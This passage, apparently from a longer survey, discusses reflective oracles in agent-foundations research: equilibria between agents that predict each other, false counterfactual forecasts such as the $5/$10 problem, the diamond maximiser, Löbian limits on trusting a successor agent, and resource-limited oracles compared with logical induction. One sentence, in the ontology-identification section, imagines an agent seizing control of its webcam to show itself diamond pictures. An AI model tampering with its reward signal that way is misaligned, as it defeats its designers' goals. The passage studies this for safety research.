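These agents also need a grain of truth to learn to predict one another, and the reflective oracle makes this possible. The paper extends the previous section's construction from environments to whole universes, so the class contains the universes in which the agents interact.

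The paper also constructs an alternative oracle that answers questions about the mixture's forecasts instead of about individual machines. Machines that run forever then add nothing to the mixture, whereas with a reflective oracle the completion lets them add arbitrary forecasts. But all agents must use the same prior, and they can plan only finitely many steps ahead because the number of oracle calls is limited.

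These agents reach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which requires only that each agent do what is best according to its own forecasts and that those forecasts match what actually happens. An agent's forecasts may link the others' actions to its own, whereas in a Nash equilibrium, an agent considering a different action treats the others' strategies as fixed.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions if each agent believes the other will make the same choice it does. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because an agent gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting against an opponent that is certain to cooperate.

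An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter because it requires all agents to use the same distribution over possible universes to determine what an action that nobody ever takes would indicate. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which this distribution keeps the other players' strategies fixed. In repeated games with known payoffs, the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and to an embedded equilibrium if they all start with the same mixture.

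### The $5 and the $10

Because an equilibrium only requires forecasts to match what happens, an agent can be wrong about an action that it never takes. Suppose that an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and is certain that it will take the $5. Its forecast for the other action is

P(payoff is $10 | takes the $10) = P(takes the $10 and payoff is $10) / P(takes the $10) = 0/0.

The agent's other beliefs don't constrain this value. If the agent forecasts a payoff of $0 for the $10 note, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. The false forecast makes the agent's prediction about itself correct, and the agent never sees any evidence against the forecast.

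A reflective oracle doesn't prevent this mistake. Suppose the agent evaluates the $10 note with a machine that repeatedly simulates the agent's choice until the simulated agent takes the $10, and then outputs 1 with probability equal to the payoff divided by 10. If the agent has any chance of taking the $10, the machine always outputs 1. The $10 note then looks better than the $5 note, which is worth 0.5 on this scale, so the agent always takes the $10.

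But if the agent never takes the $10, the machine runs forever, and the completion can give output 1 any probability, including 0. If that probability is 0, the agent takes the $5 and all the oracle's answers are consistent. So the same program takes the $10 with some reflective oracles and the $5 with others. The causal one-query agent avoids this problem because its counterfactual world program receives the action as an input instead of waiting for the agent to choose it.

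*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* fills in missing forecasts by treating certainty as the limit of beliefs that are almost certain. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 − ε to taking the $5 and receiving $5, and probability ε to taking the $10 and receiving nothing. Its forecast for taking the $10 is then $0 for every ε above 0. If the second possibility is instead taking the $10 and receiving $10, the forecast is $10. Both sets of beliefs approach the same certainty as ε shrinks to 0, so the method allows either forecast.

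The paper proves that when agents don't know the game, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so the equilibrium conditions rule out little. Agents that knew the payoffs would avoid the mistake with the $10 note, but they could still wrongly predict how other agents would respond to an untried action.

### What would prevent the mistake

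The paper's main agents have a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. One easy way to ensure this is to include a universe in which everything happens at random. The agent then never divides by zero, but its forecasts can still be wrong.

Suppose 98% of the weight is on a universe in which the agent always takes the $5. The other 2% is on universes in which it picks a note at random, and the $10 note pays $10 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. The agent then expects $4 from the $10 note, so it takes the $5. Each time it does, the universes with random choices lose about half their weight, but the 40:60 split between the payoffs stays the same. After 20 rounds, the agent gives itself about a one in 100 million chance of taking the $10 note, and still expects only $4 from it.

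An embedded equilibrium can correct the forecast if the shared distribution gives the right payoff for the $10 note. But someone then has to supply the correct answer in advance, as with the counterfactual world program.

A more reliable method is for the agent to actually take every action with some positive probability. If it picks the $10 note in 1% of rounds, it will first do so after 100 rounds on average. It will then receive $10 and rule out the hypotheses in which the note pays nothing. From then on it will usually take the $10, and occasionally taking the $5 instead will cost it an average of five cents per round.

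Exploration does much more harm when mistakes are irreversible. An agent with a 1% chance of taking a fatal action each round has a 63% chance of dying within 100 rounds. The paper leaves it to future work to adapt more careful exploration methods, such as Thompson sampling, to agents whose actions are also evidence.

Exploration can also destroy cooperation between identical agents. These agents cooperate because each predicts that if it defects, its copy will too. Neither agent defects once both are cooperating, but the prediction is true as long as both run the same deterministic program. Suppose instead that each agent independently defects by accident in 1% of rounds. When one defects, the other almost always cooperates, so each learns that defecting yields about 2.98 on average and cooperating only 1.98. Both agents then go back to defecting. Cooperation would survive if the two agents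 used the same random numbers, because they would then explore in the same rounds and their actions would always match.

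## Studying reflection apart from computational limits

The agent that wrongly leaves the $10 note has a reflective oracle, so a shortage of computing power can't explain its mistake. Agents that reason about themselves therefore have some problems that don't come from limited time or memory, and studying agents with an oracle is one way to isolate them.

### A machine that makes diamonds

Paul Christiano made this case in a comment on a problem from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015). The problem is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on a powerful enough computer. The computer can be far larger than any people could build, but it must be a finite physical object.

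Yudkowsky chose diamonds because the goal is easy to state. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and it counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state. Nobody knows how to write a program that pursues this goal, even with vast computing power. Human values are much harder to define, but that is not the only reason it is hard to give a machine good goals.

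Because the computer is part of the world, the agent has to reason about itself and any other agents like it. It also can't calculate everything it would like to know. If two such agents each have a trillion steps in which to decide, simulating the other's whole decision takes at least a trillion steps, which leaves no time to act on the result. Yudkowsky therefore includes logical uncertainty among the agent's problems, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows, such as the output of a program it has no time to run.

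In a comment, Christiano suggested imagining "a world full of (stochastic) hypercomputers" that can solve their own evaluation problems, which he identified with reflective oracles. He wrote that this "involves reflection but not computational limitations", so it seemed to capture much of what Yudkowsky cared about without the whole problem of AI. He also doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the one researchers want to solve. If he is right, his suggestion could still help, because it simplifies the computation and leaves the goal unchanged.

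Yudkowsky had proposed a different simplification, the unreflective diamond maximiser. This agent runs on a hypercomputer outside the world it acts on, and its choices don't depend on what others predict about it. It faces neither self-reference nor logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky thought the main remaining difficulty would be ontology identification, which means finding the diamonds in the agent's model of the world. Christiano's version keeps self-reference and removes only the limits on computing power.

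### The argument in premises

The case for studying reflection in this way rests on three premises:

1. Reasoning about oneself and one's equals is difficult for reasons that have nothing to do with limited computation.
2. A reflective oracle removes the limits on computation without also removing the difficulties of reflection.
3. What researchers learn about agents with the oracle carries over to agents without it.

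Fallenstein and colleagues make the more cautious claim that studying agents with reflective oracles might help to clarify which features of realistic agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world they reason about. AIXI has unlimited computing power and is not part of its world, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle is part of its world but has no need to economise on computation. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed ways to describe agents whose hardware belongs to their environment.

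For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, two one-query agents defect even though each can predict the other perfectly. Poor prediction can't explain their defection, so the cause must lie in their payoffs and the way they evaluate actions. If two slow, error-prone programs defected, researchers would have more explanations to consider.

The reverse inference is weaker. If a difficulty disappears when agents have the oracle, limited computation may have caused it, or the oracle may have removed a difficulty of reflection that the researchers wanted to study.

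### What changes with the oracle

The table lists what happens to some of the difficulties that a real agent faces.

| Difficulty | In a world with a reflective oracle |
|---|---|
| Cost of predicting other programs | Disappears |
| Uncertainty about long calculations | Disappears if the calculation eventually ends |
| Self-reference | Remains |
| Other agents that are equally powerful | Remains |
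| Choice of decision theory | Remains |
| Finding the goal in a changing model of the world | Not addressed |
| Specifying what the goal should be | Not addressed |

For example, one query to the oracle settles whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. Some mathematical uncertainty remains, because the output the oracle assigns to a search that never ends is arbitrary.

A reflective oracle doesn't determine which decision theory an agent should use. In *Forum Digest*, jessicata (2015) describes an attempt to combine reflective oracles with updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy as if the agent had not yet made its observations. The result was unsatisfactory because the agent acted as if its decision determined only the actions of its exact copies, and it had no good way to treat agents that reason similarly but not identically. jessicata also acknowledges that reflective oracles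 don't completely solve naturalised induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

Specifying the one-query agent's goal is a separate problem. Its utility function applies to descriptions of outcomes, so someone must know in advance which descriptions involve diamonds.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this is difficult even with unlimited computing power. Its example is AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs below a certain length and running time. These programs predict the agent's inputs, such as the signal from a webcam. One of them might contain a detailed model of every nearby atom, but there is no general rule for finding that model in the program, let alone for counting the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds doesn't help, because it could take control of the webcam and show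 itself pictures of diamonds.

Designers could instead allow only hypotheses that simulate universes made of classical atoms, the indivisible particles of physics before the discovery of nuclei. If every carbon atom in the simulation has the label 6, a program can easily count the 6s bonded to four other 6s.

But real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, so none of these hypotheses describes the real world directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe around that computer. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, but Arbital has no candidate formula for this kind of revision. Even a formula that worked here might not determine whether carbon-14,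 which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon.

A reflective oracle doesn't help with any of this, because it gives the probabilities of a program's outputs but not the meaning of the program's parts. An agent could forecast the webcam's signal perfectly without being able to tell how much diamond exists.

### Whether the two difficulties are separate

The program *D* does the opposite of whatever an evaluator predicts it will do, so even an arbitrarily fast evaluator can't predict it correctly. At least one difficulty of reflection therefore doesn't come from limited computation. But this difficulty may not be the main reason real agents find it hard to reason about themselves.

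An exchange about *World-models containing self-models* considers an agent whose hypotheses are all programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps. If *l* is 20, there are about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so an agent that runs them all may need about two million times *t* steps. A program that simulates the whole agent takes at least as long, so it exceeds the limit of *t* and isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Raising *t* doesn't help, because the agent's running time rises in proportion.

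The agent leaves itself out because running many hypotheses takes longer than running one, not because of a paradox. With the oracle, the agent can get forecasts without running the hypotheses, so this obstacle does not arise.

danieldewey, who took part in the exchange, thought that a bounded system should still be able to arrive at a hypothesis that contains a model of itself, given enough evidence. The main things it would need are approximation and a way to handle logical uncertainty. danieldewey asked whether reflective oracles left any part of the unbounded problem unsolved. If they don't, the remaining work on self-models is all about limited computation, which is exactly what the oracle removes.

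The agent that leaves the $10 note shows that something does remain, since it can predict itself correctly and still be wrong about actions it never takes. But danieldewey also pointed out that a model much simpler than a whole brain can roughly predict most of a person's behaviour. If rough predictions are usually enough, real agents may rarely encounter the paradoxes that require exact self-prediction.

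In a document that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, one contributor challenges this approach more directly, describing reflective reasoning as a special case of deductively limited reasoning, in which an agent can't work out everything that follows from its knowledge. On this view, removing the limits removes the broader problem of which reflection is one example, rather than isolating the problem of reflection.

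Fallenstein and colleagues' distinction between limited computation and being part of the world has a similar weakness, because being part of the world is one cause of an agent's limits. *Embedded Agency* contrasts agents inside their environment with agents such as AIXI, which have to be larger than their environment. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete, detailed copy of everything around it. An agent with a reflective oracle avoids this problem by querying the oracle about a world program, whose text can be short even if the world is huge.

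The premise that the difficulties are separate therefore holds for the contradiction in *D* and for the false forecast about the $10 note. It is less convincing for self-modelling as a whole, where much of the difficulty may come from the size of what the agent has to model.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can modify itself or build another agent needs a reason to trust the result. *unbounded analysis*, an online article about research methods, discusses this as the tiling agents problem, where the aim is to describe an agent whose own reasoning leads it to want to create a successor with the same goals.

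With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate its successor exactly and check everything it would do. The article calls this a bad solution. The agent must be larger than its successor to run such a simulation, so every generation would be weaker than the one before. The agent would also never have to reason about its successor in general terms, as a programmer does when trusting a chess program to play well without knowing its next move.

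This general kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents, along with realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty.

Researchers have studied self-trust with agents that rely on formal proofs. Suppose that an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking each of its actions, the agent needs to prove the following for every action *a*:

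> If *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that *T* can prove this statement about *a* only if *T* can prove that *a* is safe. The agent could therefore approve the successor in this way only if it could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones, which a reliable system can't do.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation's system is weaker than the last. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* describes a related result about a logic that contains a model of itself. The result uses inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. If a formula can be proved inside the model by assuming that *n* of these cardinals exist, it is also true outside the model, provided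 that *n* + 1 exist. Trusting proofs inside the model therefore requires a stronger assumption than those proofs use.

An agent with a reflective oracle can avoid proofs. It writes a program that simulates the world with the successor in it and outputs 1 if the successor causes harm. If this program always stops and the probability of harm is 0.0001, a query at threshold 0.001 returns 0, and the agent knows that the risk is at most 0.001. The successor can use the same oracle and be just as powerful as its designer, so successive generations don't have to become weaker.

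This comes close to avoiding the problem of self-trust instead of solving it. The agent gets a figure for everything the successor might do, without understanding in general why the successor is safe. It also never has to justify its confidence in the oracle, because the oracle's answers are correct by definition. A proof-based agent runs into trouble because it tries to justify confidence in its own reasoning.

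*unbounded analysis* warns that an unbounded model can simplify away the issue researchers wanted to understand, and that a paper that was too easy to write is one sign of this. But it also allows that the difficulty with proofs may be an artefact of logic and may not affect probabilistic reasoners. In that case, it asks for a demonstration of how probabilistic reasoning resolves the difficulty. Reflective oracles provide part of that demonstration by showing that equally powerful reasoners can hold accurate probabilistic beliefs about one another. It is still unexplained how a reasoner could form such beliefs without a device that guarantees them.

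The oracle also can't replace proof when an agent demands certainty, because no number of queries is guaranteed to confirm that the probability of harm is exactly 0.

### The value of solutions nobody can run

*Unbounded analysis* uses the history of computer chess as its main example of how an impractical solution can help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible sequence of legal moves. The rules end a game after a long enough stretch without progress, so the search is finite, though far too large to carry out.

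Shannon's program showed what kind of work playing chess involves, which Poe had not understood. But it took another 47 years for the computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and that required new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the final choice. If nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it on a real computer either. But a solution that needs unlimited power may be only a small part of what a real computer needs.

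The article also warns that errors are harder to notice when nobody can run the code. In the theory of reflective oracles, for example, nine years passed between the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem and the paper that repaired it.

A commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* wrote that MIRI should not have chosen the diamond problem. The commenter argued that assuming unlimited computing power (hypercomputation) encourages people to think about agents that search through all options for the one with the highest score, and called this "a subtle but serious trap". The commenter considered such agents nearly impossible to align compared with shard agents, whose behaviour comes from several learned motivations.

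This objection applies to the one-query agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It applies less to the oracle, which can also predict agents that choose in other ways. But most of the existing theory is about agents that maximise expected utility, so it is of little use to anyone who expects real agents to behave differently.

Another objection is that assuming a hypercomputer mostly produces paradoxes, because every halting oracle leaves questions that only a stronger one can answer. Reflective oracles answer this objection well, since one oracle can handle questions about all the machines that use it, and the proof that such oracles exist shows that the definition is consistent. Critics have also argued that a theory should start with finite agents and let their resources grow only at the end, because going to infinity too early can create paradoxes.

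Arbital defends hypercomputers as a simple way to describe relations between agents. Using them this way doesn't imply that prediction requires impossible powers in real life. For reflective oracles, the relation of interest is that two agents can each predict the other.

Researchers who accept this use of hypercomputers have proposed that an unbounded method should be the limit of bounded ones. A large enough ordinary computer should be able to get arbitrarily close to the ideal result, even if no such computer could exist. Solomonoff induction meets this test, as do searching for a proof when there is one and solving an infinite system of equations that is sure to have a solution. The rules for query and eval require something close to the last of these.

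Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* explains that the test matters because infinite cases have mathematical pitfalls that finite ones lack, especially where programs refer to one another. Neither kind of machine could be built. Our universe might allow about 10¹⁰⁰ computations, so a program that needs 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ steps is as impossible in practice as one that needs a halting oracle.

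### Whether reflective oracles pass the test

Reflective oracles pass the test in one sense, because the search by Leike and colleagues converges to one. The test would exclude reflective oracles that contain the answers to the halting problem.

But at every finite stage, the search loses the most important feature of the setting, an agent's ability to reason about its own evaluation. At level *k*, the search considers only runs of up to *k* steps. Checking even one candidate generally takes longer than that, because it involves simulating runs of *k* steps for up to *k* queries. If an agent carries out the search and uses the result to choose an action, its own run lasts more than *k* steps, so the candidate treats it as a machine with no output.

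Raising *k* doesn't solve this, because it also lengthens the search. At every level, the agent can predict only machines much faster than itself. The oracle at the end of the process lets machines predict their equals, but no agent that approximates it this way can.

The agents could instead share a table of answers prepared by a larger computer. They could then predict one another without any agent needing more computing power than the others. But the larger computer would be outside their class, and they would depend on it to choose among the possible equilibria. So although finite calculations converge to the numbers in a reflective oracle, agents that rely on those calculations don't approach the self-sufficiency of agents that have the oracle itself.

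### Resource-limited reflective oracles

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* takes a more direct approach and builds the limit into the definition. It proposes an oracle that gives accurate answers only about machines that run for a short enough time.

The obvious definition fails in an instructive way. Let a query specify a machine, a number *n*, a possible output and a threshold *p*. The oracle must be right about any machine that runs for at most some polynomial in *n* steps, such as *n*². Now take a program that eventually stops after an enormous number of steps, and let *V* be a machine that does the following with the input *n*:

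1. Simulate the program for *n* steps.
2. If it stops in that time, return its output.
3. If not, query the oracle about what *V* returns with the input 2ⁿ, and return the answer.

In binary, 2ⁿ has *n* + 1 digits, so *V* can write the query quickly. Each run of *V* is short compared with its input, and the oracle must be right about every run. If *V* starts with 10, the next inputs are 1,024 and 2¹⁰²⁴, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. The chain soon reaches the end of any program that stops. An oracle that meets this definition would therefore reveal the output of every program that stops, which no computable device can do.

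The post fixes this by setting one limit for the whole chain. If the first machine's input is *n*, every machine in the chain must keep its running time and query length within *f*(*n*), where *f* is an increasing function that the designer chooses. If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle can return anything. With *f*(*n*) = *n*² and *n* = 10, the limit is 100 throughout, so *V* can't use its second run to simulate 1,024 steps.

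This problem arises because a machine can use queries about itself to escape its own time limit. It does not arise in the unlimited setting, where it makes no difference how long a machine runs, or for time limits without self-reference. Studying reflection and limited computation separately would therefore miss it.

The limit also makes the set of relevant queries finite. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, which an ordinary program could work through in principle. The post concludes that a consistent set of answers exists and that the oracle is computable. A commenter replied that the existence proof didn't seem rigorous, but expected that it could be completed. The method that Fallenstein and colleagues used to turn finite sets of queries into games might be one way to complete it.

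The post also claims that a machine with this oracle can solve roughly any problem that an ordinary program can solve with *f*(*n*) units of memory, however long that program takes. The machine simulates a few steps of the program, then queries the oracle about another machine that continues from that point in the same way. The post compares this to a long line of people, each doing a little of a calculation on the same sheet of paper. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeats itself, but each machine simulates only a few of them.

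The other claim concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For example, suppose a lock has a 20-bit code and a machine tries one code at random. If some code opens the lock, the machine's chance of success is at least 1 in 1,048,576, and otherwise it is zero. Asking the oracle whether that chance is above 1 in 2,000,000 therefore determines whether a working code exists, without trying every code.

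The post describes these results as very preliminary and says they took about two hours of work. The same commenter found the proof of the memory claim unclear and noted that nobody had established an upper limit on what the machines can do. The post suggests that the oracle could probably support a reflective version of AIXI-tl, but doesn't construct one.

If the proofs can be completed, this oracle would meet the requirement for a finite version more directly than the search does. It still isn't a realistic model of limited reasoning, because the limit on a machine's running time doesn't cover the computation behind its predictions. The first machine in the line needs only enough time to write a query, but it gets the result of 10³⁰ steps.

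### Comparison with logical induction

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, includes computational limits in its model of reasoning. A logical inductor is an ordinary program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. It treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program sets its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

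Such a program can also assign prices to statements about its own prices. For each day *n*, consider the statement "the price of this statement on day *n* is below 0.3". If the price is 0.2, the statement is true, and a trader who buys a share gains $0.80. If the price is 0.4, the statement is false, and a trader who sells one gains $0.40. A trader could repeat this every day, so the inductor can avoid unlimited losses only if the prices approach 0.3.

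A contrarian machine with threshold 0.3 has the same solution when it uses a reflective oracle, since it outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The methods are also related, because the inductor uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to set its prices and requires traders' orders to vary continuously with those prices. This has the same effect as letting an oracle's answers change gradually around the threshold. The inductor doesn't need to randomise, because its price only has to be close to 0.3.

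| | Reflective oracle | Resource-limited oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary program compute it? | No | Yes, if the existence proof can be completed | Yes |
| What does it cover? | All machines with the same oracle | Machines within a fixed limit | Mathematical statements, including some about its own prices |
| When is it accurate? | At once | At once, within the limit | In the long run |
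| Who pays for the reasoning? | Nobody | Nobody in the model | The inductor |

A logical inductor also has to learn to trust itself. Its current prices come to reflect an expectation that its later prices will be more accurate. This follows from the rule about traders rather than from an assumption that its answers are correct. The logical inductor therefore addresses logical uncertainty and the source of self-trust, both of which the reflective oracle removes.

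In exchange, its guarantees are much less specific. They describe what happens eventually, generally with no useful limit on how long that takes. For example, a reflective oracle determines exactly how two agents play a single round of Matching Pennies, but the theory of logical induction doesn't determine how they play on any particular day.
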